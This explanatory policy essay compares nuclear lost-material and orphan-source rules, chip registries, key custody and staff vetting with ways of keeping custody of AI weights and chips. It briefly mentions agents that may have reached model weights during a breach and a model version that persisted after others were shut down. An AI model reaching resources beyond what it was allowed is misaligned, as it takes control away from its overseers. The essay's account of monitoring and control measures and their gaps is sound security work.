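U.S. rules define lost or missing nuclear material as "licensed material whose location is unknown". The full definition, quoted in USLegal's *Lost or Missing Licensed Nuclear Material Law and Legal Definition*, includes a shipment that has not arrived and that nobody can readily trace. Material can meet this definition without any evidence of theft.

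*Reports of theft or loss of licensed material*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a licence holder to telephone the NRC immediately if a large amount is missing and could expose people outside the controlled area. For smaller amounts, the holder must call within 30 days if the material is still missing, whether or not anyone could be at risk. Within 30 days of calling, it must also send a written report on what probably happened to the material and what it is doing to recover it. Very small amounts are exempt.

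Missing shipments have shorter deadlines. Under a rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, the shipper has one hour to report the loss of a shipment in the most dangerous category and four hours for the next category down. The shipper must also notify the NRC when it recovers lost material, according to the eCFR. A developer could seldom honestly report recovering stolen weights, because it could not know whether the thief had kept another copy.

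The NRC rules also use the phrase "loss of control", but more narrowly than "lost". A holder must report a loss of control within 24 hours only if it may have caused, or threatens to cause, a serious exposure or release. One threshold is a dose of more than 5 rems in a day, the normal annual limit for a radiation worker. Because the threat of harm is enough, this rule is still broader than California's SB 53, under which loss of control of a model counts only after it has killed or injured someone.

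Anyone who makes, sends, receives, dismantles or disposes of one of the more dangerous radioactive sources must also report the transaction, with the serial number, by the end of the next business day. The sender gives an expected arrival date and the recipient reports the arrival separately, so a source that disappears in transit leaves an incomplete entry. Every January, each holder must check its stock against the national database and resolve any differences.

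### Orphan sources

According to ICRPaedia's *Orphan source* (2019), the IAEA defines an "orphan source" as a radioactive source that is not under regulatory control, either because it never was or because somebody abandoned, lost, misplaced, stole or improperly transferred it. IAEA's *Strengthening control over radioactive sources in authorized use* (2004) adds that the source must be hazardous enough to justify regulation. IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* covers the three most dangerous categories of source but is not legally binding.

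The American definition is closer to a pure custody test. The NRC's *Orphan sources (unwanted radioactive material)* includes in its definition any sealed source, "controlled or uncontrolled", for which nobody can readily identify a responsible party. A source that is locked safely away can therefore be an orphan, for instance because its owner has gone out of business.

The same thing could happen to a model. Suppose a frontier developer goes bankrupt and its weights stay on a cloud company's servers. The staff who guarded them have left, and the cloud company considers them a customer's property. Definitions based on behaviour, theft or containment would miss this case, because no agent is misbehaving, nobody has stolen the weights, and they are still inside their permitted boundary. A custody test would cover it as soon as nobody had a clear duty to look after the weights.

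The international definition is harder to apply to AI. It includes sources that have never been under regulatory control. Governments generally do not license people to hold model weights, so almost every model would be an orphan. A custody rule for AI would first have to specify which models are dangerous enough to need a custodian and who may be one. It would make sense to exempt models no more capable than those anyone can download, as the EU's Code of Practice does for its security commitments.

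### When nobody knows whether a theft took place

When someone steals model weights by copying them, the copy never has an authorised holder, so the custody test counts the theft as a loss before any harm occurs. But the test doesn't help anyone detect the theft sooner, because the custodian of the original would honestly report that the file was where it should be.

The test is more useful when the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, for example, leaves open whether the agents reached any model's weights. Under a custody rule, the person responsible for those weights would have to show from reliable logs that nobody had copied them. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to report a loss of custody.

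In another example, OpenAI found one version of the research model only after shutting down the rest. A good custody register would have listed that version and named a contact for it.

No company can prove that nobody has ever copied a file, so the reporting rule would need a reasonable trigger. It could, for example, require a company to report any period when an unauthorised person or agent could have reached the weights and the company has no trustworthy record of what they did. Companies with poor logs would then have to report more often, which would give them a reason to improve their logs. But companies would also have a reason not to look too closely for intruders, so a regulator would have to check that they were looking.

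### A paper trail for chips

The main custody proposals for AI concern chips. Belfield suggests starting with a unique ID for each of the most advanced AI chips and a registry of who owns each one from manufacture to destruction. A basic version could rely on reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

The next step would be a chain of custody, which Belfield describes as a "paper trail" of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so every company that sells or stores chips would want to make sure that its buyers were genuine and signed for deliveries promptly.

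Inspectors would then visit factories, sellers and data centres at random to check the chips against the registry. Checking a sample would probably be enough, because training a frontier model illegally requires a great many chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that we "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Cameras that reveal tampering could confirm that chips were still in a data centre, and satellite images could help find undeclared data centres.

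They would also have officials verify the disposal of chips that an owner declares broken or obsolete. Otherwise, an owner could write off 1,000 working chips and sell them without the registry showing a discrepancy.

A chip can provide some evidence of its own location. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so if a chip were diverted from Europe to China, the delay would be far longer, and easier to detect, than the few microseconds Belfield gives. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

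Even rival states might support such a system. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States wants Russia to keep track of its uranium, and paid to help secure it after the Soviet Union collapsed. They think Washington could similarly encourage China to guard its chips, because neither government wants terrorists to have them. This argument is stronger for keeping chips from terrorists than for managing the rivalry between the two countries, since U.S. export controls are also designed to keep the best chips from China.

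### What chip custody cannot show

Chips suit custody because each one is in only one place at a time. Advanced AI chips are also rare, at about 1 in 400,000 chips by an estimate Belfield cites, and many steps in making them each depend on one to three companies. New generations quickly make old chips uncompetitive, so hoarding them does not help for long.

A developer can name a custodian for each stored copy of the weights, but a custodian who still has the file cannot be sure that nobody else has copied it.

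Even a perfect chip registry would not reveal the theft in the copied-weights case. The thief could rent chips from a cloud company that had registered every one of them. The registry would correctly show who held the chips, but not which model was running on them. Chip custody mainly hinders people who need many chips and does little to stop someone from running a single copy.

### How governments keep custody of keys

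Governments have long kept custody of the secret keys that encrypt their communications. Like model weights, these keys can be copied. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-1B* (2010) sets minimum policies for issuing, accounting for, safeguarding and disposing of this material, including an inventory every six months. A U.S. Air Force procedure (1997) requires "two-person integrity" for all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them, meaning nobody may be alone with either.

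These rules deal with copying mainly by limiting opportunities to do it. The inventory can show that a key is still there, while the second person can vouch that nobody copied it. If custody fails anyway, the government can change the key. An enemy with the old key may be able to read old messages but not new ones.

Only part of this system would transfer to AI, and neither Belfield nor Hendrycks and colleagues propose it for that use. A developer could require a witness whenever someone handles unencrypted weights. But replacing a stolen model would not make it useless, because the stolen copy would work as well as before. The system suits the keys that encrypt stored weights much better, since the developer can replace those.

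### Rules for people

A custody system is only as reliable as its custodians. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, describe several ways the U.S. government could help AI companies vet staff:

- Extend security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs. The government would investigate them fully and keep checking criminal, financial and terrorism records afterwards, but only U.S. citizens could qualify.
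- Run a narrower check, for example for links to foreign intelligence agencies, and leave the hiring decision to the company. This could include foreign nationals, but the government would need new legal powers.
- Compare names against security databases and give the company a simple pass or fail.

The simplest version has a precedent. Chemical plants used to screen workers and visitors against a terrorism watchlist, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. The law behind it expired in 2023.

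Vetting can deprive AI companies of talent because so many researchers come from abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most U.S. AI companies. They think removing these researchers would drive talent overseas, so they favour security that can stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders but not the most capable states. They would still let companies check applicants more thoroughly than employment law now allows, and would have governments share information about people whom AI companies had fired as serious security risks. Sharing this information could ruin an innocent person's career, so anyone named should have a way to challenge it.

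Mitch and colleagues list other drawbacks. The agency that handles clearances already has a backlog, and old or incomplete records can lead to unfair rejections. The checks also concentrate on terrorism and espionage, so they may miss people who are careless or need money.

Limiting access is often cheaper than judging character. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights if given the chance. If 200 people have access, the chance that at least one of them is a thief is:

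1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 18%

With 20 people, the risk is about 2%. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but shortening the list reduces the risk whatever the true figure is.

### When the custodian is the threat

By the custody test alone, the company in the insider case has not lost control, because it can establish from its records who was using the model each evening, and that person had permission to use it. The records would be useful only afterwards. If the former employer complained, investigators could use them to trace the sessions to one employee, which would be much harder with a shared account.

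Vetting would probably not have helped either, because a grudge against a former employer does not appear in a terrorism database.

Two-person approval is more likely to work. Anthropic already protects its weights partly by requiring two people to authorise certain actions. A developer could apply the same rule to any session where an internal model without the usual safeguards works on an outside network. The employee would have to name the target and show a colleague the owner's written consent. This employee had no consent, so the request would fail unless the colleague was careless or complicit.

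The rule could not cover every prompt or agent action without stalling work, since an agent may take thousands of actions in an hour. People who approve many similar requests also tend to stop reading them. The rule would work best for a few decisions that are easy to check, such as adding a new outside target, exporting weights or switching off monitoring.

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can both do something and hide it, which guards against a custodian who falsifies the records. For example, an employee in charge of the weights could copy them for a rival and then sign the inventory. If the same employee also controlled the access logs, they could remove any trace of the copying. They would need accomplices to do this if another team kept the logs and a third decided who gets access.

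None of this stops an executive who can overrule all three teams. Stopping one would require someone outside the executive's authority, such as an independent board member or a regulator, to hold a copy of the logs.

### What makes such rules work

Rules about custody also need somebody to enforce them. Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States gets private companies to follow security rules in other industries. They refer to seven regimes, but one of their tables lists eight. These cover nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, defence contractors (with separate rules for classified and other sensitive information) and cloud services for government. The regimes differ in who runs them, what they protect and whether companies have to take part, but all apply mainly to organisations outside government. The researchers also conducted 17 interviews,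 few of them with current employees of AI companies.

They found that a working regime has four elements, and that neglecting any of them leads to gaps:

- **Leadership and capacity.** The office that enforces health privacy lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while complaints rose sharply.
- **Security requirements.** Exact rules are easier to enforce but can be a poor fit. A rule that every chemical site must have a fence makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where a locked building would be better.
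- **Verification.** The Defense Department used to let contractors certify themselves. Audits in 2019 found that some had not even set up multifactor login, and many contractors now need an independent assessment.
- **Enforcement.** The electricity industry's reliability standards were voluntary for decades, and some companies did not follow them fully. Congress made them enforceable in 2005.

The evidence on verification gives reason to doubt a chip registry that relies on companies' own reports, and it supports Belfield's case for random audits.

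Mitch and colleagues then sketch four models for AI and rate each one.

| Model | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes developers of high-risk models meet security rules | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must qualify before federal agencies use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
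| Industry certification | A consortium sets rules for developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low to medium |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers choose their own practices, with shared intelligence and testing | Low | Low | Low |

The government-enforced model comes closest to a custody rule. Developers would have to report unauthorised access or data theft within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. The strictest duties would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Fines for the worst violations might begin at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, perhaps capped at 2% of annual revenue. The developer in the copied-weights case would have to report the theft once it found out. The insider case would probably still go unreported, because the employee's access was authorised.

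In the federal-use model's example tiers, a developer needs RAND's Security Level 5 before its models can handle Secret or Top Secret data, and Level 4 for law enforcement or critical infrastructure data. If the leading developers are at or just below Level 3, as recent security reviews reportedly found, they would qualify for the lowest tier at best. The government would then have to wait for them to improve their security, lower the standard or go without the best models.

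The ratings in the table are judgements rather than measurements. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which existing regime produces the best security, because too little public data exists on how well the companies in each are protected. They recommend strict government rules if one thinks AI could be catastrophic, and lighter rules if not.

### What custody costs and who gains power

A basic chip registry looks inexpensive for what it offers. Few companies make or buy large numbers of advanced chips, and they presumably track such costly equipment already. Random audits add some expense and may expose trade secrets, though inspectors could limit themselves to counting chips and checking for tampering.

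Custody of weights takes more work because a popular model runs on so many servers. A developer could name a custodian and a deputy for each permanent copy, each set of encryption keys and each cluster allowed to load the model. Naming a person for every temporary copy in memory would be pointless. Two-person approval would cause some delay, especially at night or in an emergency, so the rule should allow exceptions, which another team always reviews the next day. Requiring security clearances for every researcher would take much longer and exclude many of the people developers most need.

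Custody can also concentrate power. Belfield, like Hendrycks and colleagues, discusses chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded approval. This would make stolen chips far less useful, but whoever issued the approvals could also switch off a competitor's data centre or another country's hospitals. Belfield accepts that limiting chip exports to approved countries could seem as unfair as the division between states that may and may not have nuclear weapons. A registry concentrates much less power, because a government can use it to locate chips but not to turn them off.

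If a company cuts the number of people who can access a model's weights from 200 to 20, theft becomes less likely, but those 20 people have more power and fewer witnesses. This matters most if one of them is the chief executive. More people should therefore have access to the logs than to the weights, including people the executives cannot fire.
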